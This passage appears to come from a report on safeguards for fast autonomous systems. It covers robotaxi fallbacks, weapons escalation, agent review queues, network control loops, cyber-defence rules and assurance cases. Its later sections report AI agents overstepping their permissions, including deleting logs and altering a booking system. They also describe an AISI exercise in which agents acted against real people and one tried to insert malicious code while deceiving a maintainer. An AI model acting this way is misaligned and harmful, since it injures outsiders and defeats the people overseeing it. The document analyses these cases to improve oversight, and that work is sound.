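Even on city streets, stopping can fail as a fallback if many cars do it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. Each stop was a reasonable precaution, but the company had planned for the number of requests on an ordinary day. Staff fell behind on the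 surge of requests, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A fallback can also be wrong for a particular emergency. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was carrying out its programmed response to a collision, which was to pull out of traffic. A car therefore has to confirm that moving is safe before it pulls over.

### Systems that keep working after a fault

A *fail-safe* system stops when something breaks. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, and a car at speed needs to steer and brake until it has stopped. Such systems must be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep performing their essential functions after any single fault. A driverless car typically has a second braking system, a second way to steer, a separate power supply, and a backup computer that can at least bring the car to a stop, though it need not complete the journey.

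This limited task makes the backup much easier to build. Suppose a car's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and its backup once in 1,000 hours. If the backup needs one minute to stop the car safely, the chance that it fails during that minute is about 1 in 60,000. The main computer would then fail, and the backup fail before stopping the car, about once in 600 million hours of driving.

This result depends on the backup working when the main computer fails. If the backup can break without anyone noticing, and the car tests it only at the start of a ten-hour day, it will have been running untested for five hours on average. The chance that it has already failed is then about 1 in 200, and the rate of double failures rises to once in two million hours, which is 300 times worse. Testing the backup every minute would almost restore the original figure. (These figures are only for illustration,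 and they assume that the failures are independent.)

Knight's old Power Peg counter had a similar fault, which went unnoticed for seven years because nobody used the counter.

If a car's two computers disagree and neither reports a fault, the car has no way to determine which is right. Aircraft designers often use three or more channels, so that two that agree can outvote the third. A cheaper method is to have each computer check itself and stop sending commands when it finds an error, at which point the other takes over. This fails if a faulty computer doesn't detect its own error and keeps sending commands.

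The handover also has to fit within the time budget. At 30 m/s, a car whose backup takes half a second to take control travels 15 m without steering corrections. This is probably harmless on a straight road. In a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that went straight on during the handover would drift about 0.2 m from its path. If the handover took two seconds, it would drift 3.6 m, roughly the width of a lane.

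Once a car has stopped, recovery can proceed at human speed. Someone has to collect the passengers, move the car, find the fault and decide whether the other cars have it too. If they do, the operator may need to withdraw the whole fleet, so a transport system that relies on robotaxis needs another way to carry people.

### Fast weapons and the missing referee

Military planners worry about the equivalent of a financial flash crash. If two countries deploy automatic weapons systems that respond to each other faster than commanders can follow, a small incident could grow into a battle that neither government wanted.

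The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless case from 2011 in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a textbook on fruit flies. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other at 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% each time both updated, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

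The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose each side's system answers an attack with 1.2 times the force it received, and each takes two seconds to respond. The force used then grows by 44% every four seconds, and by more than 200 times in a minute. If both respond with 0.9 times the force, the exchange dies down to about 4% of its original level in the same time. What matters is the product of the two factors, so one side can sometimes stop the growth alone. If one side keeps its factor at 1.2 and the other reduces its own to 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the exchange slowly fades. (These figures are only for illustration, and real systems would run out of weapons.)

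There is limited evidence that this could happen in war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But this was one game, with players imagining future weapons, so it can show that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is. Purely defensive systems are less dangerous in this respect, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles gives the other side's defences nothing to shoot at. Systems that can attack the launcher, or that mistake a defensive move for an attack, are more dangerous.

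Markets recovered from the flash crash partly because an exchange could stop everyone at once. It had several advantages that no institution has in a war:

- Every E-mini trade passed through the exchange's computers, so it could stop them all by holding them there.
- Traders had agreed to its rules in advance, and could lose access to the market if they broke them.
- A pause treated everyone the same, so no firm fell behind by stopping.
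- Exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards.

A country that pauses its weapons during an exchange of fire may lose them to an enemy that keeps firing. If its pauses are predictable, the enemy can also plan to attack during one. Missile strikes also cannot be reversed afterward.

Some substitutes exist. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Similar rules could keep automatic systems far enough apart that they do not trigger each other. Governments can also use hotlines, but a call that takes ten minutes to arrange is useful only if the fighting has not already spread. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would leave at least the worst escalation to human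 judgment.

The most dependable limits are probably those a country can impose on its own weapons, such as the limits on area, duration and number of engagements in the United Nations draft. If a system may fire ten times and must then wait for a commander, its owners know the maximum loss beforehand, whatever the other side does. Brokers have to set the same kind of limit on their trading programs, but a broker that reaches its limit loses some business, whereas a ship that has used its ten shots may be hit by the eleventh missile. A navy will therefore want a higher limit for defence against missiles than for attacks on other ships, where waiting is usually less dangerous.

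## Software agents that act faster than they can be reviewed

A car's guard can calculate from speed, distance and braking whether the car is still in its safe set. No such formula exists for an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan its own steps and carry them out through other software. For example, whether it is safe to delete a file depends on who needs it, whether a copy exists, and what the person giving the instruction meant.

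Some agent actions cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user in Australia. It changed the booking system to reserve further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

Unlike a car at speed, many software agents can wait. If a coding agent pauses for an hour, its user usually loses only an hour. Software that runs a mobile network or responds to a cyberattack is less able to pause, because the traffic or the attack continues.

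### The Runtime Assurance Contract

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a formal policy, the *Runtime Assurance Contract*, for what an agent may do as evidence about its work comes in. Its six parts are easiest to follow through one of the paper's examples, an agent that prepares a medication order.

The first part is a boundary that classifies each proposed action as allowed, requiring review or denied. A medication order would require review.

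The second part, component eligibility, states which components, such as a particular version of an AI model, may do which tasks. The system rechecks eligibility before each use, because a model that was suitable under one policy or for one kind of data may not be suitable when the policy or data changes.

The third part restricts the system's next step to one of eight transitions. The system can run a component, verify evidence, retry a step, switch to another component, escalate to a person, defer while holding a safe state, release the action, or stop. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the system must retry with a fresh list and then escalate to a clinician. It can release the order only after approval.

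The fourth part of the contract states the limits of human review. It names the responsible role, the qualifications needed, the deadline for a response, and measures of reviewer capacity such as queue length and workload. The system must never treat silence as approval, and if no qualified reviewer can respond in time, it must defer or stop.

The fifth part is a record of every transition, including the versions of the data, rules and components involved. A clinician's approval covers only the versions the clinician saw, and lapses if any changes before release.

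The last part is a set of mandatory gates, each of which returns pass, fail or unknown:

release the action only if the chosen transition is "release" and every applicable gate returns "pass"

Many systems add up risk scores instead, which lets a good result on one check offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii cites an example from a software vendor's documentation in which the system quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The risk that a message is asking for someone's password has a weight of 0.45, so a message that is 85% likely to be doing so scores only 0.38 and gets through. For yes-or-no signals that each sometimes fire alone, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted sum always agrees with the gates only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which makes any single warning enough to refuse.

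Zabolotnii tested the gates on 174 invented file changes by a coding agent, half of them faulty. The gates let through 7 of the 87 faulty changes, and none after Zabolotnii revised them using the same cases. The vendor's scoring rule let through 80. An AI model from another company then wrote new cases without seeing the gates. After cases that the gates were never meant to catch were excluded and two errors in the test setup were corrected, the gates let through 16 of 62 faulty changes, about a quarter. A scoring rule tuned with hindsight let through exactly the same cases because it used the same detectors.

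The contract therefore helps combine warnings, but it cannot produce a warning when no detector gives one. In a further simulated test, a separately written program with the same policy and equally complete records did just as well. The benefit seems to come from the rules and record-keeping, so developers could get it without adopting this framework.

### One reviewer and 600 actions an hour

Zabolotnii makes review capacity part of the contract but leaves the numbers to whoever deploys the agent. Reviewing every action of an agent that issues 600 commands an hour would take several people. If the boundary refers only 5% of the commands for review, that is 30 an hour. At two minutes each, they would take up all of one reviewer's time.

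This looks like a perfect match, but it does not work. Referrals arrive unevenly, and the reviewer cannot use a quiet ten minutes to get ahead on referrals that have not arrived yet. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely around two minutes, the standard queueing formula is

average wait = review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

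| Share referred | Referrals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait for review to start | Referrals that wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 60% | 3 min | 8% |
| 4% | 24 | 80% | 8 min | 29% |
| 4.5% | 27 | 90% | 18 min | 55% |
| 4.75% | 28.5 | 95% | 38 min | 74% |

At 5% the average wait never settles. A reviewer who starts the day with an empty queue will have about 17 referrals outstanding after eight hours, on average. At 6% there will be about 50, and at 10% about 240, which is another full day's work. (If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits in the table would be half as long, but the queue would still grow without limit from 5% upwards.)

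When two reviewers share the 30 referrals an hour, the average wait drops to about 40 seconds, a far larger improvement than one might expect from doubling the staff.

Surges are harder to staff for. Suppose a single reviewer can complete 30 referrals an hour and normally receives 18, and an attack on the system raises the share of actions referred from 3% to 15% for one hour. The reviewer receives 90 referrals that hour and is left with a backlog of 60. Clearing it takes five hours, because normal work leaves room for only 12 extra referrals an hour. A reviewer with that backlog may start approving actions without reading them, which is the kind of over-reliance that the Patriot crews showed.

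Under the contract, an overload slows the agent instead. With one reviewer and a 10% referral rate, about 30 actions an hour cannot be reviewed in time, so the system has to defer or stop them. This is usually the better way to fail, though Zabolotnii acknowledges that refusing to act can also do harm, for example by delaying medical care.

Extra reviewers do nothing about the 570 actions an hour that the boundary does not refer. If one in 1,000 of these is harmful, a harmful action goes through about once every two hours. Referring more actions would catch some of them, but each extra percentage point adds 12 minutes of review to every hour. (These figures are only for illustration.)

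### Mobile networks with several controllers

In mobile networks, the decisions are not only numerous but also affect one another. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, survey research on networks that AI increasingly runs. These networks use control loops, in which software measures the state of the network, decides on a change, makes it and measures again. Several loops run at once, at very different speeds:

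| Control loop | Typical time scale | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time radio control | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Adjusting radio settings |
| Non-real-time radio control | 1 second or longer | Longer-term optimisation and policy |
| Service orchestration | Minutes or hours | Deciding which computers run which services |

A person could approve some of the orchestration decisions, but none of the fastest radio decisions.

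Belter and Głąbowski give an example in which two controllers each make a sensible decision, but network performance still suffers. Traffic is low, so an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels serving an area. A check confirms that the remaining capacity is enough. Before the carrier goes off, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The decision to switch off the carrier was correct when the system checked it, but is no longer correct given the new prediction.

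Existing tools cover parts of this problem. A *digital twin*, a live simulation of the network, can predict an action's effects. O-RAN, an open design for radio networks, lets control programs from different developers run side by side. Its methods for handling conflicts mostly follow fixed rules, and may block an action or reverse it after performance has already dropped. The survey finds no general runtime assurance layer that tracks what each decision depends on and rechecks the decision when those conditions change.

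Belter and Głąbowski sketch such a layer. It would store each action with its assumptions, such as "traffic stays below this level", and recheck those assumptions just before execution. It could then accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse one that had already taken effect. In the example, it would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off. An AI model may not be able to output its own assumptions, so the layer would start cautiously, treating a decision as valid only while the conditions under which it was made still held.

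All of this has to fit within the control loop:

decision time + assurance time + enforcement time ≤ time available

If a loop must finish in 10 milliseconds, and deciding and enforcing take 8, the layer has 2 left. Comparing every pair of controllers would soon use up that time as controllers are added, since 10 controllers make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The design therefore runs only essential checks before an action and leaves deeper analysis for later.

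When time runs out, the layer would reject the lower-priority action and allow the higher-priority one. That is a reasonable way to settle a conflict between saving energy and keeping calls connected, but it would also allow a faulty controller's action whenever that controller had the higher priority and the check was too slow. Belter and Głąbowski have not yet tested the layer, so nobody knows how much checking would fit into the fastest loops.

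### Limits that do not depend on the agent's judgment

Other safeguards restrict what the agent can do, whatever it decides. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended many of these in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

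*Least privilege* means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. An agent without permission to change logs could not have done this, however the request was worded.

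Rate limits reduce the number of actions that take effect before someone intervenes. An agent that issues 600 commands an hour will issue 50 in the five minutes a person might need to notice a problem and stop the agent. A cap of 60 an hour reduces that to five, but also makes the agent's intended work ten times slower.

The agencies also recommend introducing agents in stages. An agent might start in an isolated test environment, then get limited access, and gain more independence only if continuing evaluation supports it. A good record on easy tasks is limited evidence about harder ones, which is also a weakness of expanding a fleet of driverless cars in steps.

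Organisations should also sort actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand, and the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. For the rest, the agencies want organisations to be able to return to an earlier version that worked. Restoring a copy can recover a deleted record but cannot undo an email that someone has read.

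Some checks should be separate from the agent. The agencies suggest several independent monitors, logs that the agent cannot alter, and a second agent that compares each new task with the organisation's policy. The second agent is the weakest of these checks if it uses the same model as the first, because both agents may make the same mistake.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further interim advice on 20 August after several incidents with AI models, and said that formal guidance would follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice includes an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation quickly "pull the plug", CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports.

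### Automated cyber defence

Defenders have the strongest reason to let agents act without approval. The NCSC says attackers with AI can already find weaknesses in minutes instead of weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. In July 2026 the agency set out plans for agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

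This is in tension with advice the NCSC co-wrote two months earlier, which was to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The two are compatible only if agents gain autonomy slowly. Australia's cyber agency also recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which New Zealand's cyber agency published as joint guidance in August, contains the most specific official rule, which is that autonomous actions should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Under the guidance, AI may run several response playbooks (steps that people wrote beforehand) at machine speed during simultaneous attacks. People oversee high-impact decisions and must approve destructive or irreversible changes.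 This is close to the "action envelope" described earlier, in which an accountable person authorises a class of reversible actions in advance.

Disconnecting an office laptop would usually meet the rule. If one alarm in ten is real, the agent will disconnect nine uninfected laptops for every infected one, but a technician can reconnect each of them in a few minutes. A hospital's medication system is just as easy to reconnect, but no one can reverse the effect of a missed dose. An action should therefore count as reversible only if its consequences can be undone too. Undoing a change can also do damage. Rolling a database back to yesterday's copy, for example, can erase everything people have entered since, and the guidance lists data rollback among the changes that need approval.

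Electricity grids are a hard case because a disconnection meant to stop an attacker may also cut off customers. In their study of grids, *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that current cybersecurity and AI rules assume people are central to decisions, which is no longer true when defences act at machine speed.

### When a person was the last barrier

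The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

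In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code. According to AISI, agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and alert people stopped them where no dependable technical safeguard was in place.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert. But the behaviour had begun up to three days before that alert, which came from general security monitoring rather than a monitor designed for the exercise. Most of the exposure came from the time it took to notice the behaviour.

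The incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

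The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can work when a person has time to examine one suspicious change. Review would be much less reliable if the same person received 30 proposals an hour. AISI now plans to tighten limits on internet access and add monitoring that can block actions as they happen, so that containment does not depend on the agent's choices.

Reviewing old records raises the same problem of volume. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. One person spending two minutes on each transcript would have needed about 150 working years, so using AI was the only practical option. The result therefore depends on how reliably Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

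### How far machine guards carry over

There is a good case for using the guards used for aircraft and cars on software agents too. In the Simplex design, a simple controller can overrule a complex one, even if nobody understands how the complex one works. Many limits on software are also easier to state exactly than limits on a car. "Write only to this folder", "spend no more than $500 a day" and "send no more than 20 emails an hour" require no camera or model of the road. Engineers could prove that a small program enforces these limits, and the proof would hold whatever the agent tried, as long as every action had to pass through that program.

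The case against such limits is that they cover only part of what people want. Nobody can write an exact rule for "do not mislead a customer" or "do not weaken this program's security". Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent that may read customer records and send emails can leak the records in two permitted steps. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about learned components applies here too, because a monitor can detect an error only if the requirements are clear enough to define one. Belter and Głąbowski conclude that the principles of runtime assurance "transfer, but not directly", since a network has many controllers that change one another's conditions.

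The results so far support both views, but for different claims. An exact limit can justify strong confidence that a loss will stay below a known size. Zabolotnii's gates missed about a quarter of the faults they were meant to catch, so they justify only modest confidence that any particular action is right. The test cases were invented, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower. But developers have no formula, like the one for stopping distance, for predicting which faults their gates will miss.

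Under the contract, a learned component may never authorise a consequential action. When exact rules cannot settle whether to allow one, a person must decide, even though an AI model could judge the case. The number of reviewers therefore limits how fast the agent can safely work. This limit is often acceptable for a coding agent whose changes can wait until morning. A defensive agent in the middle of an attack cannot wait that long, so its owners have to decide beforehand how much damage from a wrong action they will accept.

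## The assurance case and who checks it

Before a fast system goes into service, someone has to decide whether its developers' safeguards and evidence are enough. These may include proofs about parts of the code, thousands of simulated runs, a tested guard and a plan for shutting everything down. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for this decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Rules for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

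### How the argument works

A case has one claim at the top, which its authors break into subclaims until each is narrow enough to test, prove or inspect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe their own method, Assurance 2.0, in which authors build the whole argument from five kinds of step. For a system that steers a light aircraft away from the ground, the steps might look like this:

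- **Concretion** makes a vague claim exact. "Acts in time" becomes "fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one for each phase of flight.
- **Substitution** swaps a claim for another that supports it. Engineers may argue that the real aircraft will recover because the simulated one does.
- **Calculation** works out a number in one claim from numbers in others.
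- **Evidence incorporation** ties a claim to a test result, a proof or a review.

The subclaims in a step should together imply the claim above them, which often requires an extra condition. The argument from simulation, for example, works only if the simulator behaves like the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby have authors state such a condition as a *side-claim* and support it separately.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt about any part of the case. The people writing the case have to refute it with further argument and evidence, or the decision-makers have to accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see how it was answered. Bloomfield and Rushby want this process to continue until nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

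Small doubts about subclaims add up. If a top claim rests on four subclaims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. On this cautious estimate, 95% confidence in the top claim requires almost 99% confidence in each subclaim.

### A case for ground-collision avoidance

In an invented example, the assurance case has this top claim: "In this type of light aircraft, flown over mapped terrain and within its normal limits, the system is acceptably safe to take the controls without asking the pilot." LeClair and colleagues suggest the first two numerical limits below for such systems.

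| Subclaim | Exact form | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It acts in time | It fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies | About 3,000 recoveries in a row without a failure, mostly in a simulator checked against flight tests; the longest possible computing time on the aircraft's own hardware |
| It does not induce accidents | It creates a danger less than once in 100,000 hours en route | Simulations of flights that were safe to begin with; analysis of how far and how fast it can move the controls |
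| It keeps working when a sensor fails | No single sensor fault stops it or makes it act wrongly | Tests with deliberate sensor faults; analysis of causes that could affect several sensors |
| People watch it in service | They would discover a large breach of the other limits within a year | A working reporting system, thresholds set beforehand, and a named person who can withdraw the system |

Evidence about induced accidents can come from physical limits as well as statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. If an autopilot physically cannot move the controls violently, that is similar evidence, although a gentle manoeuvre in the wrong place can still be dangerous.

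The claim about monitoring the system depends on the size of the fleet. If 500 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, all en route, a system exactly at the limit would create an average of one dangerous situation a year. A system five times worse would create an average of five, and would have less than a 1% chance of creating none in a year. If pilots report what happens, a year of monitoring could therefore show that a system is far over the limit, but not that it is slightly over.

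Now suppose the evidence about sensors consists of 200 tests in which engineers disconnected one of two altitude sensors and the system kept working with the other. These tests show that the system tolerates a missing reading, but the subclaim covers every kind of sensor fault, and *a sensor can also fail by giving a believable but wrong altitude*. This doubt alone defeats the subclaim. A reading that is too high may cause the system to fail to react to a real mountain, and one that is too low may cause it to pull up when nothing is wrong. The doubt therefore also defeats the claims that the system acts in time and does not induce accidents, and with them the top claim. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also began with a false reading from a single sensor.

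Assurance 2.0 includes a way to measure how little the disconnection tests prove. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

strength of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a system that tolerates every single fault has a 99% chance of passing the disconnection tests, and a system that cannot handle false readings has a 90% chance. The ratio is 1.1, so a pass would raise a reviewer's confidence from 50% to only 52%. If the engineers fed in false readings instead, the flawed system might pass only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be about 20, and a pass would raise the same reviewer's confidence to 95%. (Bloomfield and Rushby use the logarithm of this ratio.)

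The developers could address the doubt by having the system compare its two sensors. When the sensors disagree, though, the system has to switch itself off, so a single fault still stops it. If the sensors disagree for 0.5% of flying time, the system will be off in about one emergency in 200, which is five times the total rate allowed for failing to act in time. The developers therefore need a third sensor to break the tie, preferably one that uses satellite positioning instead of air pressure, because ice could block three pressure sensors at once.

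The split into four subclaims needs checking too. None of the four covers an aircraft that strays off the edge of the map, or pilots who switch the system off because it annoys them. Reviewers should probably spend much of their time looking for omissions like these. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents blamed on the systems of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that omitted a hazard, not from systems that failed to meet their requirements.

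### What the main methods require

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, splits the top claim of its standard argument in two: the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and it remains safe outside it. Following this argument would have exposed the missing map, because the developers of the ground-avoidance system would have had to show that it recognises the edge of its map and responds sensibly there.

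SACE has eight stages, in which developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, specify how the system should operate safely, derive safety requirements, justify the design, manage hazardous failures, deal with operation outside that context, and verify the result. Version 1.1 came out on 27 July 2026, four years after the first edition, and mainly revises the verification stage.

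The same university's AMLAS method covers a single learned component, such as a network that looks for cranes and power lines missing from the map. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification on inputs not used in training, and deployment. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a road-sign detector. If verification shows that the detector misses signs in low sun, for instance, the developers may have to tighten the requirement, collect more images and retrain it. AMLAS deals mainly with networks trained on labelled examples before use, not with large language models.

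UL 4600 is broader, requiring a safety case for a whole autonomous product and listing many topics to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the latest edition, which added lorries. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own topics rather than treat the lists as complete.

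| Method | Subject | Main requirement | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE | A whole autonomous system, before deployment | Arguments for operation inside and outside the defined context | A definition of "sufficiently safe"; component evidence; monitoring in service |
| AMLAS | One learned component | A link from each system hazard to the component's requirements, data and tests | The system's hazards and safety requirements |
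| UL 4600 | An autonomous vehicle or similar product | A safety case that addresses the listed topics | Topics specific to the product; most security detail |
| Assurance 2.0 | Any assurance case | Watertight steps, weighed evidence and answered doubts | The hazards and technical evidence |

The four are largely complementary. A developer could use York's templates to build the argument, UL 4600's lists to look for gaps and Assurance 2.0 to test the reasoning.

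International standards for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, do not yet fully address autonomous systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the two main car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are insufficient for self-driving cars. It describes them as covering faults and functional shortcomings, and recommends UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

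The published document for AI in general is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and available methods. ISO/IEC plans to follow it with a more detailed specification, TS 22440. The part containing examples was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The 2024 report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries are close to the third. Engineers disagree about how far to rely on the first two.

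### Trusting the component or the guard

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assuring an AI component. The "trustworthiness" approach gives the component credit for careful data collection, training and testing. The "dependability" approach, which they favour, gives the component little or no credit and relies on the guards around it. Practice ranges between the two.

The argument for guards is that engineers can justify a much stronger claim about a simple guard they fully understand than about a large learned component. Most of the evidence about the learned component comes from tests, which cannot establish very low failure rates in any practical time. Engineers have long taken a similar approach to off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin. Bloomfield and Rushby also object to frameworks that reduce an AI model's risks only by adjusting the same model, which they compare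 to a fox guarding the henhouse.

However, a guard helps only with hazards it can detect. If Paterson and colleagues' detector reads a 30 mph sign as 60, the car will speed down a clear road, and the emergency brake will not engage because there is no obstacle. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a collision guard does not stop a car from blocking a fire engine without touching it. Guards can also restrict the system they protect, because a car may have to give up its best manoeuvre, even a safe one, to avoid setting off an over-sensitive emergency brake. For hazards that a guard cannot detect, the developers need evidence about the component itself.

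Each side is right about different hazards. Guards suit ground avoidance, drones confined to a block of airspace and agents with a spending limit, because conventional equipment can detect a breach. Evidence about the component matters most for reading signs or medical scans, where there may be no simpler way to check the answer. A car needs both, and its safety case should state how much it relies on the AI to control each hazard. If a hazard needs a lower failure rate than the component's tests can support, and no guard can detect it, the developers have no safety case for that use and have to narrow it.

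### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case starts with the conclusion its writers want to reach, which encourages them to look for evidence that supports it. The best-known example of what can result involves a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach, so their safety depended on what other people had checked beforehand.

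The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about 18 months before the aircraft was lost. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

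The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how many there were. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But many of those flying hours were poor evidence about the risk in 2006. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. The RAF had also begun to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

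The problem went beyond one aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. Authors argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Outside consultants wrote long documents with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave also warns that complex argument diagrams, some of them yards long, can give false comfort.

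Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, in a shorter form and under the name "Risk Cases". The Nimrod evidence supports this view more than abandoning them, because the Nimrod safety case had listed the fatal hazard, but nobody assessed it properly before the people responsible accepted the work.

Assurance 2.0's rule that authors must answer every doubt would have made it harder to overlook so many open hazards. But the rule also lets people accept a remaining risk. The ministry's team could have used that option much as it used the word "Tolerable", so someone would still have had to ask what justified the rating.

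### Finding the flaws before an accident does

Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but QinetiQ's independence was not enough. An assessor also needs the time to read the evidence, the skill to challenge it and a way to stop approval. Haddon-Cave's wish to have cases written in-house is compatible with independent assessment. The people who operate a system are well placed to write the case because they know most about how the system is really used, while outsiders are better placed to check it because they have less reason to defend its conclusion.

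*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that it lacked at least one.

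The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that causing severe harm requires stealth. They found Knight Capital's trading loss and the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both, one faulty change passed through ordinary controls and caused enormous damage without anyone hiding anything. These cases undermine DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, although, because they were accidents, they do not show that an AI could deliberately choose such a change and get it approved. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained which Google teams would use the model.

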